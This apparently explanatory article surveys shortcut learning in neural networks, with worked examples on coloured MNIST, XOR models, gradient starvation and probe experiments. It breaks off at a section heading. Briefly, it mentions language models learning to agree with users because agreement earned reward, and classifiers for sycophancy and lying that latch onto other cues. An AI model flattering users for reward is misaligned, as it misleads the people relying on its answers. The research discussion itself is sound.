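# Are Shortcut Features Less Stable Than Intended Features During Learning?

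## What a shortcut is and what "stable" can mean

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but is not what the designers wanted the model to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on each hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. Engineers would like to remove such cues without having to identify them beforehand, and many of their methods look for whatever is stable. "Stable" has several meanings, however, and a shortcut can be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

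A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised training, every example comes with a label, the correct answer. The network produces an answer, a loss function measures the error, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many small batches of examples turns an initially random function into a useful one. The loss depends only on the network's answers, so it is the same however the network reaches them.

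A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) formally defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers. It calls f useful if f correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, where x is the input and y is the label, coded as +1 or −1. The intended feature, which many papers call the core feature, is the one the designers want the model to use.

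### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) built the standard small example from MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. It gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, it coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the resulting label in 80% of one set of training images, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test images.

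Shape is the intended feature here and colour is the shortcut. A network trained in the usual way, to minimise average error, scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. Using colour alone would give 85% and 10%, so the network had learned mostly colour. A network given the same images in greyscale scored about 73% on both.

Majority examples are images whose colour matches the label, and minority examples are images whose colour does not. During training, following colour leads the network to the wrong label only on the minority examples. The link between colour and label is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. It does harm only if the model learns to use it.

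The designers' choice of task, not anything in the images, makes shape the intended feature and colour the shortcut. If they had wanted to sort the digits by ink, colour would be the intended feature and shape the distraction. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with photographs of land birds and waterbirds. A model that uses the water behind the bird is relying on a shortcut if the task is to identify birds, but on the intended feature if the task is to identify habitats.

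The bird survey also illustrates the difference between correlations that exist in the world and those introduced by sampling. Both can mislead a model. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between waterbirds and water will recur in most new collections of bird photographs. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected and probably will not recur in most new collections.

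### Three definitions that disagree

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut in use:

- The distribution-shift definition: a shortcut gives high accuracy on fresh examples from the same source as the training data and fails on data from a different source.
- The causal definition: a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. A hospital's watermark on an electrocardiogram, an example in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, may correlate with heart disease but has no part in producing it.
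- The brittleness definition: a shortcut is a feature that adversarial changes can overturn, meaning small alterations to the input that someone has chosen in order to mislead the model.

Colour in the digit task meets the distribution-shift definition. It also meets the causal definition, because Arjovsky and colleagues derived the colour from the label. It does not meet the brittleness definition, because turning a red digit green takes a large change to the pixels, whereas adversarial alterations are usually too small to see. Ilyas and colleagues report the opposite case, in which brittle features predict well on ordinary test images.

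The causal definition also counts as spurious some correlations that nobody would expect to fail. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, and neither causes the other. The correlation between them is therefore spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

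Even the intended feature may be an effect of the label rather than a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students about handwritten digits. One reports the view that the pixels are an effect of the number the writer had in mind, which would make shape an effect of the true label. The other objects that people produce the labels by looking at the pixels, which would make shape a cause of the label.

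The distinction between shortcut and intended features is even less clear in language data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) considers the word "not" in the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The word is often necessary for a contradiction but never sufficient. It is spurious in the paper's sense because it does not suffice for the label, but deleting it would remove part of what the task requires.

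Researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that 44% objected to a correlation because it does not generalise and 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, with some giving both reasons. Only 4% gave a causal reason.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, make the distribution-shift idea more precise. They call a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it carries none. This definition fits the coloured digits badly. In the test images, colour still carries plenty of information about the label, but the correlation is reversed. And if no labels had been flipped, shape would completely determine the label and colour would add nothing even in training, although a network could still learn to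 rely on colour.

Under a looser definition that covers more of the literature, a shortcut predicts the label in training, is easier to learn than the intended feature, and fails when the correlation changes. The second condition is the most doubtful, since the bird survey notes that models sometimes learn a spurious correlation that is no easier to learn than the real one.

### Using a feature and merely containing it

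Reliance is how much a feature affects a network's output. Decodability is how well the feature can be read from the network's internal state. A feature can be decodable even if it has no influence on the output.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure both reliance and decodability. To measure reliance, they use a balanced set of inputs, in which the shortcut agrees with the intended feature exactly half the time. They average f(x)·sgn(h(x)) over these inputs, where f(x) is the feature, coded as +1 or −1, and sgn(h(x)) is the network's answer in the same code. A network that used only colour would score 1 for colour and 0 for shape. To measure decodability, they freeze all but the network's last layer, refit that layer to predict the feature in question, again on balanced data, and compute the same average.

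*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcut bias as a network's reliance on a shortcut minus the reliance that the best possible classifier would show, because some reliance can be statistically justified. On the coloured digits, colour matches the training labels more often than shape does, so the best classifier for the training data also follows colour. A network that follows colour therefore has no shortcut bias by this measure, and its poor test score comes from the data rather than from any quirk of the network.

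A network does not necessarily rely on a feature that can be decoded from its activations, and untrained networks show this most clearly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images of coloured, textured shapes to untrained image-recognition networks and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the upper layers. In one of these networks, AlexNet, they could decode the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, although the network had not yet learned any task for which to use it.

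The intended feature also needs to be measured separately. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) splits shortcut learning into encoding the spurious feature and forgetting the core one, and finds that shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding and deep layers to forgetting. A network may therefore encode colour without forgetting shape.

### Five senses of stability

With these measures in hand, "stable" can mean at least five things, each of which calls for a different experiment.

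- Retention over training time. The feature stays in the network after the network has learned the intended feature. To test this, save a copy of the network (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, and see whether reliance on colour, or its decodability, falls once the score for shape has levelled off.
- Agreement between runs. Networks that start from different random weights end up with the same feature. To test this, train several on the same data and compare their reliance scores, or check whether they represent the same pairs of images as similar.
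- Resistance to perturbation. The feature still predicts the label after small changes to the input. Ilyas and colleagues measure this by replacing f(x) with f(x+δ), where δ is the worst change within a set limit, and asking whether the average of y·f(x+δ) stays above zero.
- Constancy across environments. An environment is one source or condition of training data, such as one hospital, within which the correlations are fixed. To test constancy, compare how well the feature predicts the label in each. For colour the figures are 80%, 90% and 10%; for shape they are 75% throughout.
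- Survival of later training. The feature outlasts further training on other data or for another goal. To test this, measure reliance before and after. The question matters most for language models, which go through several stages of training and may learn in one of them to agree with the user because agreement earned reward.

Measuring reliance and measuring decodability can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature is retained or survives later training. For example, further training may stop colour from affecting the network's answers but leave it fully decodable inside the network. Refitting the last layer could then make the answers depend on colour again.

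Learning speed, the number of training steps a network needs to pick up a feature, is separate from all five. It doesn't show what happens to the feature afterwards. When Li and colleagues trained a network on a two-class version of the coloured digits, it learned colour very quickly, but shape later became dominant. Shortcuts are also not always learned quickly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a bird classifier with two shortcut labels, one of which the network learned more slowly than the true label in the early phase. The network began by calling every picture a land bird, the more common answer, and as a result a measure based on early learning missed the slower shortcut.

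### The common assumption and the filters built on it

Researchers commonly assume that shortcuts are less stable than intended features, and that a procedure that keeps only stable features will therefore remove them. Arjovsky and colleagues write that spurious correlations "do not appear to be stable properties". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that these correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

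The assumption comes from several lines of research. Invariant learning uses an idea from the study of causation, that causal relationships hold across environments while accidental ones vary. Work on group robustness looks for the groups of examples on which a model does worst, usually minority groups. Research on adversarial examples links unwanted features to brittleness. Studies of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before or instead of complex ones, connect easy features with both kinds of failure.

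A robustness filter is any procedure that keeps the features that pass a stability test and suppresses the rest. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent one. It scores a set of features by the average loss across environments plus λ times the variance of that loss between environments, and it favours low scores. A larger λ gives stability more weight relative to accuracy. When the loss is the error rate on the two sets of coloured training digits, colour alone errs on 20% and 10% of the images, which gives an average of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. Shape alone errs on 25% of both, which gives an average of 0.25 and no variance. Shape therefore gets the better score only if λ is above 40. With a smaller λ, the filter keeps colour, even though colour is unstable by the filter's own measure.

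Instability across environments is the only kind that follows from the definition of a shortcut. A shortcut fails when its correlation with the label changes, so it must do worse in some environment. This guarantee is weak because the environment is unspecified. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every possible distribution, so requiring complete generality would make every feature spurious. If colour had matched 90% of the labels in both sets of training digits, its correlation with the label would have been constant across all the data available to the filter, and it would have been more accurate than shape.

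The definition of a shortcut implies nothing about the other four senses of stability. How long a network keeps a feature, whether another run finds it, and whether later training removes it all depend on the network and the training procedure, and the definition does not constrain them when the correlation stays the same. Resistance to perturbation depends on how much the input must change to alter the feature, which for red and green ink is a great deal. Ease of learning, if it affects stability at all, may even favour the shortcut, because many separate runs could be expected to find a cue that is already readable in an untrained network.

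## Why simple cues are often learned first

At the start of training, gradient descent changes a network's weights mainly in response to features that individually correlate with the label. A feature that is informative only in combination with others produces almost no gradient at this stage. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a case in which this early difference determines which feature SGD prioritizes.

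### A shortcut next to an XOR

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same (y = −x₁x₂). The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the share of minority examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

At λ = 0.1, x₃ agrees with the label 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time, so its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Together, x₁ and x₂ determine the label completely, but neither helps predict it alone. Each has a correlation of 0 with the label, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ from it.

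The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The network multiplies each neuron's output by an output weight, a, and averages the results. All the weights start tiny, so the network's first answers are close to zero and every example counts equally in the loss. The first training step therefore changes a neuron's input weights by ηa times the average of y·x, where η is the learning rate. Only examples on which the neuron is active contribute to the average.

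For the weight on x₃, this average is ½ − λ, or 0.4 when λ is 0.1. This is half the correlation because the neuron is active on about half of the examples. If the neuron were always active, the changes to the weights on x₁ and x₂ would be zero. XOR therefore gets a gradient only from examples where x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active. These are roughly a 1/√d fraction of all examples, since the noise usually outweighs two inputs. With 100 inputs, the XOR part of a typical neuron starts growing at about a tenth of the speed of the shortcut part.

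LaBonte and Muthukumar then follow the network through three phases:

- Phase Ia is very short. A neuron supports the shortcut only if its output weight and its weight on x₃ have the same sign, and some neurons start with opposite signs. Gradient descent pushes the weight on x₃ through zero until the signs match in every neuron.
- In phase Ib, the shortcut part grows geometrically, which means that each step adds a fixed fraction of its current size. Nothing suppresses the XOR part yet. It also grows geometrically, but from a much smaller start. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is simply the sign of x₃ on nearly every input.
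- Phase II takes up most of the training. The shortcut part grows more slowly, and the XOR part almost stops growing.

The slowdown in phase II comes from the loss function. An example's margin is y times the network's output, so it is positive when the answer is correct and large when the network is also confident. The example's weight in the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once the shortcut gives the majority examples large margins, they contribute little to the gradient, although the network could also have learned XOR from them. The minority examples have equally large negative margins and so nearly full weight, but there are too few of them to compensate.

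LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples as d grows. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network would learn XOR from a comparable number of examples. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the share of minority examples must go to zero. The proof needs this condition only in phase II; the analysis of the earlier phases also holds for a constant λ.

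With a constant λ, the shortcut part stops growing when the upward push from the many majority examples, which the model already fits well, equals the downward push from the few minority examples, which it badly misclassifies. At λ = 0.1, this happens at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Both groups still push the XOR part up because XOR is correct on all of them. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500.

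The theory for this case is preliminary and covers a single idealised neuron. In that neuron, the XOR part grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. If the minority share is cut from 10% to 1%, an XOR part that starts at a size of 0.001 takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut. With only a few counterexamples, the network may therefore still learn the intended feature, but only after a long time.

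### Gradient starvation

Phase II is an example of gradient starvation, in which a network learns some predictive features and the others never receive enough gradient to develop. Pezeshki and colleagues described it formally in 2021. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) illustrates it with photographs of cows. If the cows always appear with grass, a network can classify the photographs by the grass. The gradients from those photographs then become very small, and training no longer pushes the network to learn what a cow looks like.

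In the extreme case, there are no minority examples. Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, in 2020. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR, a collection of small colour pictures. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. All the networks they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the answers. Larger networks, standard regularisation, ensembles and training on adversarial examples made no difference.

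Such networks can also learn to use the photograph. Yunis trained a four-layer network on the same data and identified the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, meaning the input patterns that the matrix amplifies most. He then trained a new network that could not use those directions, added that network's strongest directions to the forbidden list, and repeated the process. To measure how much each network relied on the digits and the photographs, he swapped one or the other between the classes without changing the labels. In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 60% error.

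The later networks were less accurate on ordinary test images, so the photographs were usable but harder to learn from. The method also failed on larger image classifiers. But it does show that in the small network, learning the easier feature prevented the network from learning the harder one. In the first round, using the digit had already brought the training error close to zero, and ignoring the photograph did not raise it.

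### Predictivity and availability

XOR is obviously harder than a single input mathematically, but with real images it is less clear what makes one feature easier than another. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The theory of gradient starvation combines these two properties in a single measure of strength.

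They generated artificial data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability independently. To make a feature more available, they amplified it, so it accounted for more of the variation in the input. They could also make it less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers that the network would have to undo. The intended feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks favoured it. When the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 but its amplification was 64 times that of the intended feature, networks still relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and linear networks showed little of it.

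Their theory for wide two-layer ReLU networks estimates how much extra amplification makes up for lower predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before amplification, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to a μ of 1.04. In this simplified setting, the less predictive feature needs only about 24% more amplification for the network to be more sensitive to it. The derivation assumes that the classes have little spread and approximates the network's behaviour with a polynomial, so the figure indicates the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

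In images, a feature is more available when it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong habitat.

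Availability can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks such as classifying tissue samples and textiles, where most of the information is in fine texture. They split each image into frequency components, from smooth variation such as shading to fine detail. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the smoothest components. Removing those components from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the networks had neglected more predictive information. Relying on the smooth components lowers accuracy even when the training and test data come from the same source, so these components do not fit the usual definition of a shortcut.

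### Why some features have a head start

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* derives the speed of learning from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, this matrix stays almost constant during training, so the error splits into independent components, called eigenfunctions. With a squared-error loss, each component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, κ is the component's eigenvalue and t is the number of steps. By the time one component has lost 99% of its error, another with a tenth of the eigenvalue has lost only 37%.

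When a linear network is trained on clustered data, directions that point to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. In a dataset where 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, the large clusters are those in which bird and background agree. The network therefore fits what these clusters have in common sooner than what distinguishes the exceptions.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* also shows that large clusters keep more influence after training has converged. Suppose the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster with a share π of the data then gets a final weight of π/(s + π), where s is the average variance within clusters. If s is 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and a cluster with 2.5% gets 0.024, a thirteenfold difference. Cluster size matters much less when the examples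 within each cluster are nearly identical. If s is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71.

These are the weights of the best linear fit to the training data, so more training would not remove the difference. The larger clusters also kept their influence when the training procedure penalised large margins. Earlier work had identified gradient descent's tendency to seek large margins as a main cause of shortcut learning, but this result shows that it cannot be the only one. The result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the advantage here comes from the number of examples in a cluster, not from how prominent a feature is in the input. However, the proofs cover only linear networks, and the evidence for nonlinear ones is experimental.

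### How more data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple features as a form of data compression. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. You could first send a model that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits is

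L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given the model),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and N is the number of examples. The cost of the model is fixed, whereas the cost of the corrections grows with the data. A crude but short model is therefore cheapest for a small dataset, and a longer, more accurate model becomes worthwhile for a large one.

In a version of the coloured digits where shape determines the label completely and colour matches it 90% of the time, predicting from colour leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label and predicting from shape leaves none. If the shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description of the model and labels after about 2,100 images. In the original version, which has 25% label noise, colour leaves 0.61 bits on average and shape leaves 0.81. Colour is then both simpler and more predictive, so a model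 that used only shape would give a longer total description however much data there was.

The theory predicts that more data can help or harm. If the intended feature is complex but predicts better than the shortcut, more data eventually makes it worth learning. If the intended feature is simple but imperfect, more data can make a complex cue worth learning even though it works only in the training environments. Marty and colleagues tested the harmful case by adding small watermarks to coloured digits. Each environment drew its watermarks from a separate bank of patterns, so a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then declined as the networks switched to the watermarks.

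To estimate the length of a model's description, the researchers added up the extra errors that a network makes on new examples before it has fully learned the feature. By this definition, a simple feature is one that a network can learn from few examples, so using the measure to explain why simple features are easy to learn would be circular. The theory can still be tested by checking whether description lengths measured separately for each feature predict what happens when the features compete. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

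These experiments show the order in which cues are learned as dataset size increases, not over training time. Each network was trained from scratch on a fixed number of examples, so a network that relies on shape when trained on 10,000 images did not necessarily rely on colour earlier in training.

### Which easy features do harm

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that spurious features do harm only when they are easier to learn than the intended feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on its answer for an example. To find it, they classify the example at each layer by the labels of the training examples with the most similar activations, and take the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes.

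Each image was a stacked pair, with the spurious feature in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half. The halves came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) and CIFAR-10, and each half perfectly predicted the label in training. A ResNet-18 was trained on each combination, then tested with the top half blanked out. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

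| Spurious half | Intended half | Accuracy without the spurious half |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. A harder spurious half had almost no effect on the network's ability to use the intended half, while an easier one usually eliminated that ability. The last row is less clear, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs.

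How hard a cue is to learn also depends on the network. In another of their examples, the position of a white patch reveals whether a digit is odd or even. A fully connected network can learn this shortcut, but a network that processes patches of the image separately and ignores their order cannot.

A cue that is harder to learn than the intended feature can still do harm if it improves accuracy enough, so the rule that only easier features do harm does not hold in general. The watermarks that Marty and colleagues used were harder to learn than the digits, but they predicted the label better, and networks with enough data came to rely on them. In the stacked images, the intended half already predicted the label perfectly, so a harder cue could not improve accuracy.

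Prediction depth can nevertheless give early warning of a shortcut. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) from chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis but is useless for finding untreated patients. After one pass through the training data, many examples already had a very low prediction depth, which is suspicious for a task that radiologists find difficult. Maps of the image regions that influenced the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUC, which measures how well it ranks ill patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.94 when the ill patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

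In all the experiments, the warning sign of low prediction depth appeared within two passes through the data, and accuracy curves did not reveal the problem. But low prediction depth only identifies examples that are easy for the network. If the task is easy, the intended feature will produce the same pattern, so someone still has to inspect what the early layers are using.

### Language models

Fine-tuned language models also learn easy cues. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In a set share of the training examples, negative sentences were in all capitals and positive ones in all lower case. The models scored 93.2% and 91.8% on unaltered test sentences when trained without this cue,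 but 49.0% and 60.2% when 99% of the training examples contained it.

Even at a share of 90%, Llama scored 14.4 points lower on unaltered sentences than on sentences with the cue, and Gemma scored 17.4 points lower. The type of cue also mattered. When Singh instead marked positive sentences with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2", Gemma still scored 84.2% on unaltered sentences at a share of 99%. The two cues were equally predictive, so predictivity alone cannot explain the difference. These scores measure how much the finished models rely on a cue, but not when they learned it.

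Which feature a model follows can also depend on the training method. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language. They repeated the experiment with many pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts which feature the model will follow and how firmly. These predictions were right more than 90% of the time for pairs left out of the calculation.

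A linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations without changing the model, produced a noticeably different ranking. A feature's strength for the probe closely matched how far the feature shifted the model's average activations. The size of this shift explained much less about a feature's strength in fine-tuning, where a single unusual string planted in a passage could be a strong feature. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probe. A feature's strength therefore depends on the training method.

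Sycophancy and lying were among the weakest features under both methods. A classifier meant to detect sycophancy could easily learn some other property that accompanied it in the training examples. The experiments were exploratory and mostly used one small model. Harmful advice in particular was a more competitive feature in a larger model.

### What happens after the head start

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers a limited number of steps, so it does not show what would happen in a longer run. In their simulations with a constant λ, the shortcut part grew geometrically and then shrank geometrically, but it did not disappear. Methods such as Just Train Twice, which uses a network's early mistakes to find minority examples, require the network to learn the shortcut first but not to lose it later.

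The chest X-ray network gives some evidence that the shortcut persists during training. Murali and colleagues found that the number of examples with a low prediction depth (those classified in the early layers) stayed nearly constant as training continued, while harder examples gradually settled in the later layers. This does not establish that the network's final answers depended on chest drains as much at the end of training as at the beginning. Testing that would require measuring its reliance on them at successive checkpoints.

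## Whether a shortcut fades once the intended feature is learned

A network that starts with a shortcut and later learns the intended feature could drop the shortcut or keep both. Qiu and colleagues tracked both features throughout training, using artificial data in which they could set the difficulty of each. When the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label, the networks stopped following it but kept it in their internal state.

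### Boolean shortcuts

Each input in these data is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. One group of positions determines the intended feature, which always equals the label. A separate group determines the shortcut, and the remaining positions are noise. The shortcut agrees with the label on a share λ of the examples, so at λ = 0.5 it carries no information. (In the XOR model, λ was the share of minority examples. Here it is the share of majority examples.)

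Both features are Boolean functions, which turn a list of two-valued inputs into a two-valued answer. Qiu and colleagues used two families:

- A parity function multiplies its inputs together. As with XOR, knowing only some of them does not help.
- A staircase function adds up x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and gives +1 if the sum is at least zero. For the inputs +1, +1 and −1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the result is +1, whereas their parity is −1. A network can learn x₁ first, use it to learn x₁x₂, and continue one step at a time.

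Learning time grows exponentially with the number of inputs for parities but only polynomially for staircases, whose learning curves look more like those of real datasets. In the main parity experiment, the shortcut used 4 inputs and the intended feature used 10, so the shortcut was easier to learn. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and received fresh examples at every step, so they could not memorise the data. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how much the networks relied on each feature and how decodable it was.

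The shortcut delayed learning of the intended feature but did not prevent it. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. The delay was small up to a λ of about 0.8 and then rose steeply, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature caused a delay. As a rough theoretical estimate, once the shortcut has the best weight it can have on its own, the gradient towards the intended feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. When examples were limited, the slower learning also made the final networks less accurate.

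In the parity experiments, the network first followed the shortcut almost completely and only later switched to the intended feature. In the staircase experiments it learned parts of both at the same time, and with harder shortcuts and limited data there was no clear boundary between the two phases.

At high λ, the shortcut remained highly decodable long after the network had learned the intended feature, and the weights of the neurons that computed the shortcut stayed large. A penalty on large weights did not change this. At a λ of about 0.6, however, both the decodability and the weights declined as the network learned the intended feature. Whether a network keeps a shortcut therefore depends on how strong the correlation was.

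The two features can coexist partly because different neurons compute them. Almost all the neurons that learned the shortcut early kept their large weights on its inputs. The intended feature developed in other neurons, which had not responded to the shortcut at the start. LaBonte and Muthukumar also found separate subnetworks in their XOR simulations when the minority share was constant.

Image networks can also represent the shortcut and the intended feature with mostly separate neurons. Waterbirds is a standard dataset that places land birds and waterbirds on photographs of land or water, with a matching background in 95% of the training images. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the type of bird and once to predict the background. The bird classifier gave substantial weight to 135 neurons and the background classifier to 72, with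 only 6 in common. Both scored about 0.83 on balanced data, so the background could be predicted from the trained network's features about as well as the bird could.

### Why training does not erase the shortcut

The XOR model used the logistic loss, under which an example's weight in the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin). Suppose a network follows the shortcut and gives the majority (90% of examples) a margin of +4 and the minority (10%) a margin of −4. Each majority example then has a weight of 0.018 and each minority example 0.982. Multiplied by each group's share of the data, these weights come to 0.016 and 0.098, so the minority contributes about six times as much to the gradient as the majority.

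This gradient can correct the minority examples by weakening the shortcut or by strengthening the intended feature. Weakening the shortcut raises the loss on the majority examples, while strengthening the intended feature lowers the loss on every example. Once the intended feature has raised the minority's margin to +4 as well, the minority's total gradient falls from 0.098 to 0.0018, which leaves almost none to remove the shortcut.

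The same asymmetry appears at the very start of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that the majority group's margin always grows at a slowing rate in this phase, while the minority group's can accelerate upwards if the shortcut is strong.

Qiu and colleagues analyse the later stage with a simplified network whose output is γc times the intended feature plus γs times the shortcut. Majority examples then have a margin of γc + γs and minority examples a margin of γc − γs, so the average loss is

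λ ln(1 + e^−(γc + γs)) + (1 − λ) ln(1 + e^−(γc − γs)).

At λ = 0.9, the γs that minimises this loss is 2.2 when γc is 0, as in the XOR model, and 1.1 when γc is 4. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best γs approaches ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)) as γc grows without limit, which is still 1.1 at λ = 0.9, although Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero. The shortcut still lowers the loss slightly because it makes the network more confident on nine of every ten examples and less confident on the tenth. At λ = 0.6 the limit is only 0.2, which fits the forgetting the researchers observed at that strength.

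γs may not even fall to 1.1, because its gradient becomes so small. At γc = 8 and γs = 2.2, the gradient is about 0.0003, compared with 0.4 at the start of training.

A network may retain a shortcut without its answers showing it. With γc = 4 and γs = 1.1, majority examples have a margin of 5.1 and minority examples a margin of 2.9. Both are positive, so every answer is correct and measured reliance on the shortcut is zero. But if poor image quality reduced the intended feature's contribution below 1.1, the shortcut would determine the answer.

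The result also depends on the loss function. A squared-error loss penalises outputs that are too large as well as too small. If the intended feature already gives the correct output of +1 or −1, any remaining γs produces an average error of γs², and the gradient pushes γs to zero. The logistic loss does not penalise overshooting.

### When the network loses the intended rule instead

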